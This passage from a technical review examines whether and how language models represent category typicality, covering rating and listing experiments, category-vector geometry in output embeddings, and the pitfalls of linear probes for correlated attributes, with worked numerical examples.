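| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
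| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Accuracy rises with the gap, as it should if the models' answers partly reflect typicality. But each group has only 55 to 75 pairs, so guessing could easily produce an accuracy anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.6. Only the top three models in the table clearly score above that range, and only when the gap is large.

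Perplexity is probably a noisy measure here because it covers the whole sentence, including the example's name. Misra and colleagues, who avoided this problem, noted that RoBERTa splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", and that the second piece is so predictable after the first that it distorts the probability of the whole sentence. The problem is worse in Italian, where the names of examples are often phrases of several words. The low accuracies are therefore weak evidence that the models have not learned which examples are typical.

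When the same models listed examples freely, they matched people even less well. Mistral NeMo did best, but on average only 24% of its five most available examples were among people's top five. Llama 3.1 70B, which was best at choosing, matched only 21%, so success at one task didn't guarantee success at the other. Mistral NeMo did better than its average for dogs, where it shared the German shepherd, the golden retriever and the labrador with the Italian speakers but listed a beagle and a husky instead of a dachshund and a chihuahua. Models also invented examples by extending a familiar pattern, such as a candelabrum with 13 arms.

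### Asking for a rating

Direct ratings can match human data much better. Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate examples of eight categories from 1 to 10 in five languages. They told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country, and explained typicality using a robin and a penguin (birds were not one of the eight categories). They ranked the examples by the average of ten ratings and compared this ranking with how often people named each example when listing members of the category.

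| | People who listed examples | Mean correlation with the model's ratings | Estimated share of GPT-4o's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 200 students | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| English | 246 adults | 0.69 | 28% |
| German | 20 people | 0.46 | 1.8% |
| Spanish | 284 students | 0.44 | 2.8% |
| Portuguese | over 300 children | 0.17 | 2.3% |

The amount of training text does not explain the order of the languages, since French did best with about a tenth as much text as English. Differences in the human data probably explain part of it. The Portuguese lists came from children as young as three, and the German ones from only 20 people. The averages also combine categories with different results. In most languages, the model's answers matched people's well for animals and musical instruments, but often poorly for professions and vegetables.

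The English result is the easiest to compare with vectors because Vemuri and colleagues used lists from the same American study. The cosines in their best text model had a mean correlation of 0.43 over 27 categories, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings reached a correlation of 0.69 over eight categories. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* also cites a study by Heyman and Heyman (2024) in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings reached correlations of 0.60 to 0.64.

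These results fit the idea that a model works out how typical an item is when asked, because the prompt names the item and the category and defines the property to judge. But OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o-mini's vectors, so nobody outside the company can check whether a better measure would find the same typicality ranking in them. The model may also have seen the published human data during training, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. If so, a high correlation would partly reflect memory of those data.

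### One model, several tasks

If a model's answers came from one stable set of concepts, different tasks should give similar estimates of how alike those concepts are. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. It estimated their similarity from three sources: lists of their attributes, choices of which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, and ratings of pairs on a seven-point scale.

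People's similarity judgments were largely consistent across the three tasks, although some people worked in Dutch in Belgium and others in English in the United States. Similarities from attribute lists accounted for 96% of the variance in those from three-word choices and 84% of the variance in those from ratings. The figure for choices and ratings was 72%. GPT-3, then one of the best models, was less consistent. Its attribute lists and its choices each accounted for at least 69% of the variance in every set of human similarities, but its ratings accounted for only 14% to 51%, and for less than half of the variance in its own answers on the other two tasks.

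Suresh and colleagues suggest that models may have no stable conceptual core and organise what they know differently for each prompt. That would favour the explanation that models assemble knowledge when asked. But most of the inconsistency comes from the rating task, so GPT-3 may just have been bad at using a numerical scale. Newer models seem to be better at this. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), models rated each word on ten dimensions, and the similarities between words were closer to people's for GPT-4, its successors and DeepSeek-V3 than for GPT-3.5.

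GPT-3's attribute lists depend heavily on how the question is worded. When GPT-3 listed attributes freely, it gave 786 matches between a thing and an attribute. Asking it a yes-or-no question about every possible combination raised the number to 7,845, or 45% of all combinations. Free listing misses much of what a model will confirm. But GPT-3 probably answered yes too readily, because 45% is a high share for a set that is half tools and half reptiles and amphibians.

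The completed lists accounted for 66% of the variance in similarities calculated from GPT-3's vectors. That figure may mostly reflect the difference between tools and animals, which is much easier to represent than the order of typicality within either group.

### Answers and vectors from the same models

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared answers with hidden states on a much larger scale. They used eight open, instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model received a cue word with 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to it. Each cue came up 313 times, so that every other noun was a candidate for it once. In the free-association task, the model produced five words for each cue and repeated this 126 times.

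The researchers treated two cues as similar if they led to similar answers. They subtracted the average vector from the cues' hidden states, then correlated the cosines between these states with the answer similarities over 500,000 pairs of words. Averaged over models, layers and prompts, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The researchers compared both tasks with the same hidden states, so the difference must come from the tasks.

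Schiekiera and colleagues attribute it to sparse data. Suppose a model answers "robin" with "red", "breast", "nest", "worm" and "spring", and "sparrow" with "brown", "small", "seed", "chirp" and "wing". The lists share no words, so the two birds' similarity based on these answers is zero. Forced choice makes this less likely because the answers to every cue come from the same 5,000 words.

Free associations also depend on how researchers sample them. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) varied temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At higher temperatures, the associations of Mistral, Llama and Qwen models generally became less like those people usually give. Noise in free answers can therefore make them match the vectors poorly, even if the vectors are good.

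The correlation also depended on the choice of vectors. For forced choice, it was 0.35 when the researchers averaged a word's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences, and 0.46 when they took them from the forced-choice instructions. Hidden states from the free-association instructions also gave 0.46, and those from a question about the word's meaning gave 0.43. A prompt that focuses on the word seems to help whatever it asks, so the increase may not come from models assembling relevant knowledge when asked. The best layer was about 72% of the way through the network for ordinary sentences and about 30% for the other prompts.

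The experiment measured how related words are, which is different from typicality. "Robin" is closely related to "nest", but a robin is not an example of a nest. Much of the match also reflects what language models have in common. Schiekiera and colleagues predicted a model's cosines from older word vectors and the hidden states of the other seven models, and these predictors explained 56.9% of the variance on new words. Adding the model's own answers raised this only to 58.7%.

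### What models can rate but rarely mention

Noise can't explain every difference between tasks. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models abstract nouns such as "justice" and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into four groups: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and verbal associations. For each group, they measured how closely its share of the models' answers correlated with its share of people's answers across the nouns.

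No model's average correlation was above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned inner states less. They also agreed with one another much more than with people. Random noise would have made the models disagree with one another too, so their differences from people must be systematic.

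The results were very different when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 dimensions, such as emotion, colour and social life. The best model scored about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at free generation. The two experiments used different words, which may explain part of the difference.

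The researchers also looked inside two Gemma 3 models with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rebuild a hidden state using only a few of many units, called latents. For most dimensions, the best latent's activity had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. Some of these figures are probably too high because they picked the best latent from many candidates. When they fixed a latent related to social life at a high value, the smaller model listed more social properties.

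The prompts used to measure the latents asked for properties rather than a rating, so the models had the information available just before they would have started to list properties. This makes it less likely that the models assemble the information only when asked for a rating, at least for dimensions such as emotion and social life. A model's free answers can thus leave out information that its hidden states contain.

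## What shape does a category have in a model's representation space?

Measuring typicality by closeness to a centroid assumes that a category is a cloud of points around a centre. Researchers have proposed other shapes, each with different implications for typicality.

| Shape of "bird" | What makes something a bird | Implication for typicality |
|---|---|---|
| A point | Lying close enough to the point | Closer members are more typical |
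| A convex region | Lying inside the region | Central members may be more typical, but need not be |
| One corner of a simplex (a triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions) | Lying at the bird corner | All birds lie at the same corner, so typicality must be elsewhere or absent |
| A region with a sharp boundary | Lying on the right side of the boundary | Members may still vary inside the region |

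### Convex regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent things in *conceptual spaces*, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness. He suggested that natural concepts occupy convex regions of these spaces, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. For example, if two shades are red, every shade on the line between them is red too, so someone who has seen a few reds can classify the shades in between.

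Prototypes produce convex regions. Suppose that every category has a prototype and that an item x belongs to the category with the nearest one. Then x belongs with prototype p instead of prototype q if

|x − p|² ≤ |x − q|², which simplifies to 2(q − p) · x ≤ |q|² − |p|²

The simplified condition is linear in x, so the border between the two categories is flat. With several rival prototypes, the region around p is the overlap of several regions, each with one flat border. Each of these regions is convex, so their overlap is too. A definition that sets upper and lower limits on each dimension also produces a convex region, so convexity can't be used to decide between prototype theory and the classical view.

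In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) tested for convexity in two ways. In the first, they took two items that a network assigned to the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their hidden states. They then ran each point through the remaining layers and counted how many were assigned to that class. The second test allows for curved regions. They linked each hidden state to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two members of a class, and counted how many of the items along it belonged to the class.

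They found approximately convex regions in networks for images, sound, human movement, text and medical images. Fine-tuning a network on labelled examples generally made the regions more convex. Fine-tuned networks also tended to be better at recognising classes whose regions had been more convex before fine-tuning.

The last layer's regions are convex whatever the network has learned, because that layer picks the class with the highest linear score, so only convexity in the earlier layers is informative. We can also infer little about typicality from convexity. Stretching or squeezing a space along one axis keeps straight lines straight, so convex regions stay convex, but it can change which member is closest to the centre. Suppose two birds lie at (2, 0) and (0, 1) and the centre is at (0, 0). The second bird is closer, but if we shrink the first axis to a quarter of its length, the first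 bird moves to (0.5, 0) and becomes the closer one.

### A vector for "animal"

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a more specific shape. Their theory covers only a language model's last step, which compares the final hidden state h with the output vector u of each possible next token. They first transform the output vectors:

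g(w) = Cov(u)^(−1/2) (u(w) − mean of u)

This transformation, called *whitening*, subtracts the average output vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary's output vectors vary equally in every direction. A matching change to the hidden states keeps the model's probabilities the same. Whitening is meant to put properties that can vary freely, such as a person's sex and the language of a text, at right angles. Victor Veitch, one of the paper's authors, said in a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that the ordinary dot product generally doesn't put such properties at right angles and that the researchers impose this condition.

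They then define a vector for "animal". Adding it to the hidden state should make animal words more likely without changing which animal the model favours. If it favoured "dog" over "cat", it would be partly a dog vector. In the transformed space,

log (P(dog) / P(cat)) = h · (g(dog) − g(cat))

Adding v(animal) to h changes this by v(animal) · (g(dog) − g(cat)). The change has to be zero, so "dog" and "cat" must have the same dot product with v(animal). The same argument applies to every pair of animal words and every pair of non-animal words. A suitable choice of origin makes the shared value for non-animal words zero. In the paper's words, "cat" is "exactly as much animal as" "dog" is.

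Adding v(animal) should also leave the odds of birds against other animals unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that v(animal) must therefore be at right angles to the difference v(bird) − v(animal). Here is a toy example in which v(animal) = (3, 0, 0) and v(bird) = (3, 4, 0):

| | Output vector | Dot product with v(animal) | Dot product with v(bird) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (3, 4, 2) | 9 | 25 |
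| Penguin | (3, 4, −2) | 9 | 25 |
| Dog | (3, −2.25, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| Rock | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the two category vectors is (0, 4, 0), which is at right angles to v(animal). The category vectors have a cosine of 0.6, because every bird is an animal.

Categories that exclude one another, such as mammals, birds and fish, form a simplex. If a model can give these three any combination of probabilities, their vectors must form a triangle. If the vectors lay on one line, the model couldn't move along it to make fish more likely without also changing the odds of mammals against birds. Four such categories form a tetrahedron, and so on. Each corner represents a whole category, so all birds should lie at the bird corner when projected onto the triangle, and a bat that lay closer to that corner than other mammals do would break the pattern.

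### Where typicality could be

The robin and the penguin in the table have the same dot product with v(bird), so that vector represents membership but not typicality. They differ only in the third entry, which is at right angles to both category vectors. That entry could record typicality or where the birds live, and the theory doesn't determine which.

The equal dot products follow from how Park and colleagues define a category vector, not from a finding in a model. They treat a category as a set of words, with each word either in the set or not, which is close to the classical view of categories. They expect training to make the members' dot products only approximately equal, spread narrowly around a common value. The spread could follow typicality, but they did not compare it with human ratings.

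Their way of estimating the vectors also makes typicality harder to find there. They use linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which a category's members differ from other words but vary little among themselves. They also tried the members' centroid, but preferred the first method because members varied more along the centroid. Someone studying typicality would want to examine that extra variation.

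The theory also restricts only the words the model might output. The hidden state after "A robin is a" can point more strongly towards "bird" than the hidden state after "A penguin is a". So the typicality Misra and colleagues found in sentence probabilities doesn't contradict the theory.

### Tests with WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, each with an output vector of 2,048 entries. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept those with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. Results for nouns in Llama 3 8B were similar.

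For each category, the researchers estimated the category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members' scores fell to about 0. Words in the same category must therefore share something in their vectors.

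They also added category directions to the hidden state and measured how the log odds of word pairs changed. The figures are means and standard deviations over all pairs.

| Direction added | Pairs that should change | Pairs that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 (plants and animals) | −0.06 ± 1.22 (mammals and reptiles) |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 (fluids and solids) | 0.38 ± 1.54 (crystals and foods) |
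| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 (scientists and contestants) | −0.15 ± 1.14 (athletes and players) |

The averages fit the theory, but the effect varies a lot among the pairs whose odds should not change. A change of 1.22 in log odds multiplies or divides the odds by more than three, so adding the animal direction favours some mammals over some reptiles and does the opposite for others. These differences might partly reflect typicality. The change in log odds is also just the dot product of the added direction with the difference between two output vectors. It would be the same after any text, so the test doesn't intervene on the model's processing.

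The cosine between a category's vector and the difference between that vector and its subcategory's vector was close to zero across the hierarchy, but only with whitening. The theory predicts a cosine of about zero.

### Do random words form the same shapes?

The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles and simplices appear almost anywhere in a whitened space with so many dimensions. In its tests, the original code produced the same shapes for five lists of unrelated words, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The shapes also appeared when random, untrained vectors replaced the model's output vectors.

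Their explanation uses an invented category. Suppose that six tokens, a to f, have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a the only "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then

v(blegg) · v(lant) = 1/3 and v(blegg) · v(blegg) = 1/3

The difference v(lant) − v(blegg) is therefore at right angles to v(blegg), even though the categories are meaningless. (The post adds the vectors instead of averaging them, which gives a dot product of −2 instead of zero, but the argument works with averages.) The argument requires only that one list of words contains the other and that the words' vectors are nearly at right angles, as random vectors with 2,048 entries usually are. Training may not change this much, since *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that static embeddings start out nearly orthogonal and largely stay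 so.

The published version of Park and colleagues' paper includes a similar derivation and a control for it. They drew a separate random sample of 70% of the words for each category, so that the subcategory's list was no longer contained in the larger one. The cosine then fell to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. For averages of random vectors, the expected cosine is −0.24 if the larger category has twice as many words and −0.16 if it has four times as many. The shuffled result is therefore what unrelated words should give, and the different result with real vectors means that the words in a category share something that unrelated words lack.

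Another control in the paper is less useful. When the researchers replaced the parent category with a random one, the cosine was still far from zero, which they took as evidence that high dimensions alone don't explain the result. But if two vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine between one of them and their difference has an absolute value of about 0.71. The control would therefore give a cosine far from zero even if all the categories were orthogonal.

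The critique is strongest against the paper's plots. Park and colleagues estimated the vectors used in the plots from all of the category's words, so even a random list of words should separate neatly from the rest of the vocabulary. A reader commented under the post that the code also seems to set the plot's two axes at right angles by construction. But the critique doesn't explain why words left out of the estimate also scored close to 1. That result is better evidence than any of the right angles that the model's output vectors encode categories, though it only concerns category membership.

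The post also objects that words for joy score about zero on the sadness vector, although joy and sadness are opposites. The theory predicts this because neither "bliss" nor "table" is a kind of sadness, so a membership vector treats them alike. Such a vector is therefore a poor measure of anything that comes in degrees. Whitening may also remove useful information, since *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that mild departures from right angles reflect associations that people make.

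*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that the hierarchy comes from which words appear near one another and does not need exactly orthogonal directions. The original method covers only the final layer and single-token names, so *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies earlier layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category of baseball players.

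### A sharp boundary between 9 and 10

People often find it easier to tell two things apart when a category boundary runs between them. For example, two speech sounds seem more different if one is heard as "b" and the other as "p" than if both are heard as "b", even when the physical difference is the same. Psychologists call this *categorical perception*. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for this effect in language models' representations of numbers.

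He put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences, averaged each number's hidden states over four of them, and measured the cosine distance between every pair of numbers. He then compared two predictions of these distances:

continuous: |log x − log y|

with a boundary: |log x − log y| + 1 if only one of the numbers is below 10

Under the continuous prediction, 9 and 10 are slightly closer (0.105) than 8 and 9 (0.118). Adding a boundary between 9 and 10 increases their predicted distance to 1.105. The table shows how much the boundary improved the prediction's rank correlation with the models' distances, averaged over about half of each model's layers. The last column is a control with a boundary at 150, where the number of digits doesn't change.

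| | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Control at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 |

The effect is clear at 100 but small at 10. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the effect at 10 barely exceeds the control at 150, although a second control at 15 made the predictions worse in all six models. The distance from 9 to 10 was also 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers.

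The boundary probably comes from how people write numbers. Most of the models use more tokens for 10 than for 9, but Llama uses one token for each and still shows the effect, so the effect doesn't require a change in token count. Cacioli found no such boundary at about 22°C, between cold and hot temperatures, and concluded that knowing a category is not enough to produce one. However, his temperatures ran from −20°C to 100°C and included several changes in digit count, which could hide a weaker effect. People may also disagree about where "hot" begins, whereas the number of digits has an exact definition.

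The models' answers didn't always match their geometry. When asked to sort numbers by how many digits they have, Gemma switched answers at exactly 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12. The instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Phi models showed no clear switch, although Phi had the largest effects in the table.

Cacioli also tested whether Llama 3 8B Instruct uses the boundary. He trained a probe to separate numbers below 10 from the rest, added the probe's direction to the hidden states, and measured how the model's confidence changed when it judged which of two numbers was larger. He also added ten random directions of the same length for comparison. At layer 5, the category direction changed the log odds by 0.62, against 0.009 for the random directions. At layer 16, the category direction changed them by 0.018, against 0.002 for the random directions.

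He concluded that the category direction matters in early layers but hardly at all in later ones, where the boundary is clearest. However, he scaled the added vector by the size of the probe's weights, which can differ between layers, so the intervention may have been weaker in later layers. The random directions also had less effect at layer 16, which fits this explanation.

The random directions used as a control also can't rule out an effect of size. Numbers of 10 and above are larger than the others, so the probe's direction may partly represent size, which would affect judgments about which number is larger. A direction that separates numbers below 15 from the rest would be a better control. Even at layer 5, the effect was small next to the model's usual log odds of about 8.

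The best-fitting prediction is a boundary with gradual differences on each side. A sharply defined category can therefore still have graded structure inside it, just as people consider some triangles more typical than others.

### How context moves the members

All of these shapes were measured with one set of sentences or with none. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context. They studied 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. To see how context moves concepts, they took about 1,000 words and compared each word's hidden state in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", with its hidden states in prompts about its category, sensory properties, typical situations, feelings or general knowledge.

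Words moved in different ways, and the most important single direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in their movements. In the four models with detailed results, more concrete words deviated less from the average direction (correlations between −0.21 and −0.41), and words with many close neighbours in Word2Vec moved less (−0.22 to −0.32). The pattern of movements was partly shared between models. Hu and colleagues could predict a word's movement in one model from the movements of other words in that model, weighting each by how similarly it and the target word moved in a different model.

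This matters for typicality because a prompt that moved all birds by the same vector would leave their distances from their centroid unchanged, while unequal movements can change how the birds rank by distance. A prompt about categories could therefore move the robin closer to the centroid and the penguin further away, which would fit the idea that models compute typicality when prompted. Hu and colleagues didn't measure typicality, so this possibility is untested in their work.

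### Splitting a vector into item, class and interaction

A vector can also be divided into what belongs to the word, what belongs to the category, and what belongs only to the combination. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, did this for words that can be either nouns or verbs, such as "walk". They averaged a word's hidden states separately for each use and wrote each average as

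M(walk, verb) = overall mean + item(walk) + class(verb) + interaction(walk, verb)

The item part is the average for "walk" over both uses minus the overall mean. The class part is the average for all verbs minus the overall mean. The interaction is whatever is left. Here is an example with vectors that have only one entry:

| | Noun | Verb | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Run | 4 | 12 | 8 |
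| *Mean* | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The item part for "walk" is 4 − 6 = −2, and the class part for verbs is 9 − 6 = 3. Adding both to the overall mean of 6 gives a predicted value of 7 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 6, so the interaction is −1.

In six language models, Houghton and colleagues found that the item and class parts were nearly at right angles. The interaction appeared consistently, grew across layers, and contained information about the class that the class part lacked. An interaction can also appear even when the data contain none. The researchers trained small networks on artificial languages in which words and classes only added together. The widest networks with a nonlinear layer still showed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, against about 5% expected by chance, although it typically made up only about half a percent of the representation.

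Nouns and verbs are grammatical classes, but the same division could apply to categories of things. The class part is the same for every member, like the equal dot products in Park and colleagues' theory, so it can't make one member more typical than another. Typicality has to come from the item and interaction parts. A tomato may be a typical vegetable but an atypical fruit. If the model had one typicality direction for all categories, the item part alone would make the tomato equally typical of both, relative to their other members, so the difference would have to come from the interaction. If the model had a separate direction for each category, the item part alone could produce the difference. Researchers could test this with things that belong to two categories, but not with robins, which are always birds, because the item and interaction parts can't be separated when only one category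 is observed.

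## Can a probe separate a category or attribute from those that occur with it?

Cacioli's probe for numbers below 10 may partly detect a number's size, and any probe for an attribute that usually occurs with others has the same problem. For example, a probe for feathers may also detect flight, and a probe for birds may detect feathers, flight and song.

### Training and scoring a probe

For a yes/no attribute such as "has feathers", a researcher collects hidden states for many animals and labels each one +1 or −1. The probe consists of a direction w and a constant b, and it answers yes when w · h + b is positive. Training adjusts w and b to minimise

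Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w · h + b))) + λ|w|²

where h is an animal's hidden state and y is its label. A feathered animal with a score of 3 adds only 0.05 to the sum, while one with a score of −3 adds 3.05. The last term penalises a long w, which makes it harder for the probe to fit random labels. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used probes of this kind to find out whether hidden states show what sort of tool a user's request requires.

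For graded ratings, researchers usually use *ridge regression*, which keeps the penalty but minimises the squared difference between w · h + b and the rating. They score both kinds of probe on items left out of training, usually by accuracy for yes/no attributes and by R² for ratings. R² is the share of the variance in the ratings that the predictions account for. It is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average rating and negative for one that does worse.

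### People's lists as labels

The labels often come from people's attribute lists, much like those that Rosch and Mervis collected. *Feature2Vec* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2019) used two standard collections. The McRae norms (2005) cover 541 concepts and 2,526 attributes, and the CSLB norms (2014) cover 638 concepts and 2,725 attributes. A concept has an attribute if at least five people listed it, and the number of people who did can serve as a graded label. Feature2Vec used GloVe vectors to rank the attributes for each new concept, then took as many from the top as people had listed, so ten for a concept with ten listed attributes. On average, this recovered 35% of the listed attributes in the McRae norms and 44% in the CSLB norms, compared with about 90% for concepts used in training.

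Some of these errors come from gaps in the lists. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (Chronis, Mahowald and Erk, 2023), which predicted attributes from BERT's hidden states, notes that "has teeth" counts as a mistake for "cat" because the norms don't include it. People list a small part of what they know. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that people list a long neck for giraffes and swans but, when asked, agree that a beer bottle and a cello have one too.

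They used two language models to check every possible pair of a concept and an attribute, which raised the average number of attributes per concept from about 20 to about 700. Some of the added attributes are probably false. Labels from language models also make a probe's success harder to interpret, because the probed model may make the same mistakes as the models that supplied the labels.

### Fifty-eight word properties, layer by layer

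Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained ridge probes for 58 properties of English words at every layer of ten models, from BERT-large to Qwen3-32B. The properties included how concrete, pleasant and frequent a word is, the age at which people learn it and how quickly they recognise it, but not typicality. In each run, the researchers drew 4,000 words at random from about 10,000, trained the probes on four fifths of the sample and tested them on the rest.

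They compared three ways of obtaining a word's hidden state: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging over 50 ordinary sentences. Context improved the results for all 58 properties. Averaging over sentences worked best, and the question worked almost as well. Across models, frequency tended to be easiest to read in early layers, and pleasantness and concreteness in later ones.

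The main score was *selectivity*, the R² of the probe minus the R² of a control probe trained on shuffled ratings. The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any property in any model. However, the control probe's R² was always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, so subtracting it raised the score, most of all where the control did worst. This matters for the encoders, where the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by plain R². For the decoders, the figure was below 1% by both measures, so the evidence that late layers are rarely the best is stronger for the decoders.

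Many of the 58 properties are also correlated with one another. People learn frequent words earlier and recognise them faster, so a probe for the age at which people learn a word could do well by detecting how frequent the word is. Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully separate such properties.

### Why the directions mix

A small calculation shows how correlated attributes become mixed. Let A be 1 if an animal has feathers and 0 if not, and let B be 1 if it flies and 0 if not. Suppose that a model stores the two attributes apart, so that

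h = A·w_A + B·w_B + noise

where w_A and w_B have length 1 and are at right angles. Suppose also that 90% of feathered animals fly, as do 30% of the others, such as bats and many insects. The simplest way to estimate the feather direction is to subtract the average hidden state of the animals without feathers from that of the animals with them. (Researchers build semantic axes from antonyms in a similar way.) The noise averages out, which leaves

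mean with feathers = w_A + 0.9·w_B

mean without feathers = 0.3·w_B

difference = w_A + 0.6·w_B

The difference has length √(1 + 0.36), or about 1.17. Its cosine is therefore 1/1.17 = 0.86 with the true feather direction and 0.6/1.17 = 0.51 with the true flight direction. If half the animals have feathers, the same method applied to flight gives w_B + 0.625·w_A. The two estimated directions have a cosine of 0.89, even though the model stores the two attributes at right angles.

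Here are the scores of four animals on the estimated feather direction, ignoring noise:

| | Feathers | Flies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Penguin | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Bat | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.8 sorts all four animals correctly, so accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. But the probe scores the robin as more feathered than the penguin, and the bat as more feathered than the dog, even though the model represents no such difference.

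A "bird" probe's scores can match human typicality ratings even if the model does not represent typicality itself. Suppose that a hidden state is a sum of many attribute directions at right angles, and that a researcher estimates a "bird" direction by subtracting the average hidden state for other animals from the average for birds. The weight of each attribute in that direction is the share of birds that have it minus the share of other animals that have it. A bird therefore scores highly if it has attributes that are common among birds and rare elsewhere, which is close to Rosch and Mervis's definition of family resemblance. A robin will score higher than a penguin even if the model stores each attribute only as present or absent and has no direction for typicality. A match with human ratings does show that the hidden states contain the relevant attributes.

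Trained probes do better than the difference in means because they can use the penguins and bats to correct the direction. With the same proportions and a noise variance of 0.25 along each direction, a least-squares probe gives w_A + 0.375·w_B, whose cosine is 0.94 with the feather direction and 0.35 with the flight direction. The flight component shrinks as the noise decreases. A stronger penalty on w has the same effect as more noise and moves the probe back towards the difference in means.

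Even when feathers alone would separate the labels perfectly, a probe may also use flight. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for *max-margin* classifiers, which use the direction with the widest gap between the two classes. Logistic probes approach the same solution on separable data if they train long enough without regularization.

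To see why, suppose that the hardest cases are a flying bird with a feather value of only 0.6 in its hidden state and a flightless mammal with a value of 0.4. A probe that reads only feathers separates the classes by 0.2. Tilting it to w_A + 0.4·w_B raises the bird's score without changing the mammal's, and the gap grows to 0.56, even with penguins and bats included. Training therefore favors the tilted probe, even though the feathers-only probe already made no errors.

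### Balanced items and joint regression

The mixture disappears if flight is equally common among animals with and without feathers. Suppose that a researcher has 200 animals in the proportions above:

| | Fly | Don't fly |
|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 90 | 10 |
| No feathers | 30 | 70 |

Keeping ten animals from each cell makes flight equally common in both rows, so the difference in means equals w_A, apart from noise. But this discards 160 of the 200 animals. It also makes the ten flightless birds a quarter of the data, and label errors tend to make up a larger share of small cells. If people forgot to list flight for five of the 90 flying birds, a third of the birds labeled flightless would be able to fly.

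A joint regression avoids discarding data. The researcher fits

h = c + A·a + B·b

to all 200 animals, where the vectors a and b estimate w_A and w_B, and c is a constant vector. In this example, the variance of the estimate of w_A is about a third of what it would be with 40 balanced animals. The method assumes that attributes simply add up, which the interactions found by Houghton and colleagues call into question. It also corrects only for the attributes that the researcher includes. Beaks and wings would remain mixed with feathers unless they had columns of their own.

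Some correlations have no exceptions. Among living animals, every bird has feathers and everything with feathers is a bird. The "bird" and "feathers" columns in a regression are therefore identical, so the regression can estimate only the sum of the two directions, and adding more animals doesn't separate them. A correlation with exceptions on one side is easier to handle. All birds lay eggs, but so do frogs and most fish, so comparing birds with these animals holds egg-laying constant.

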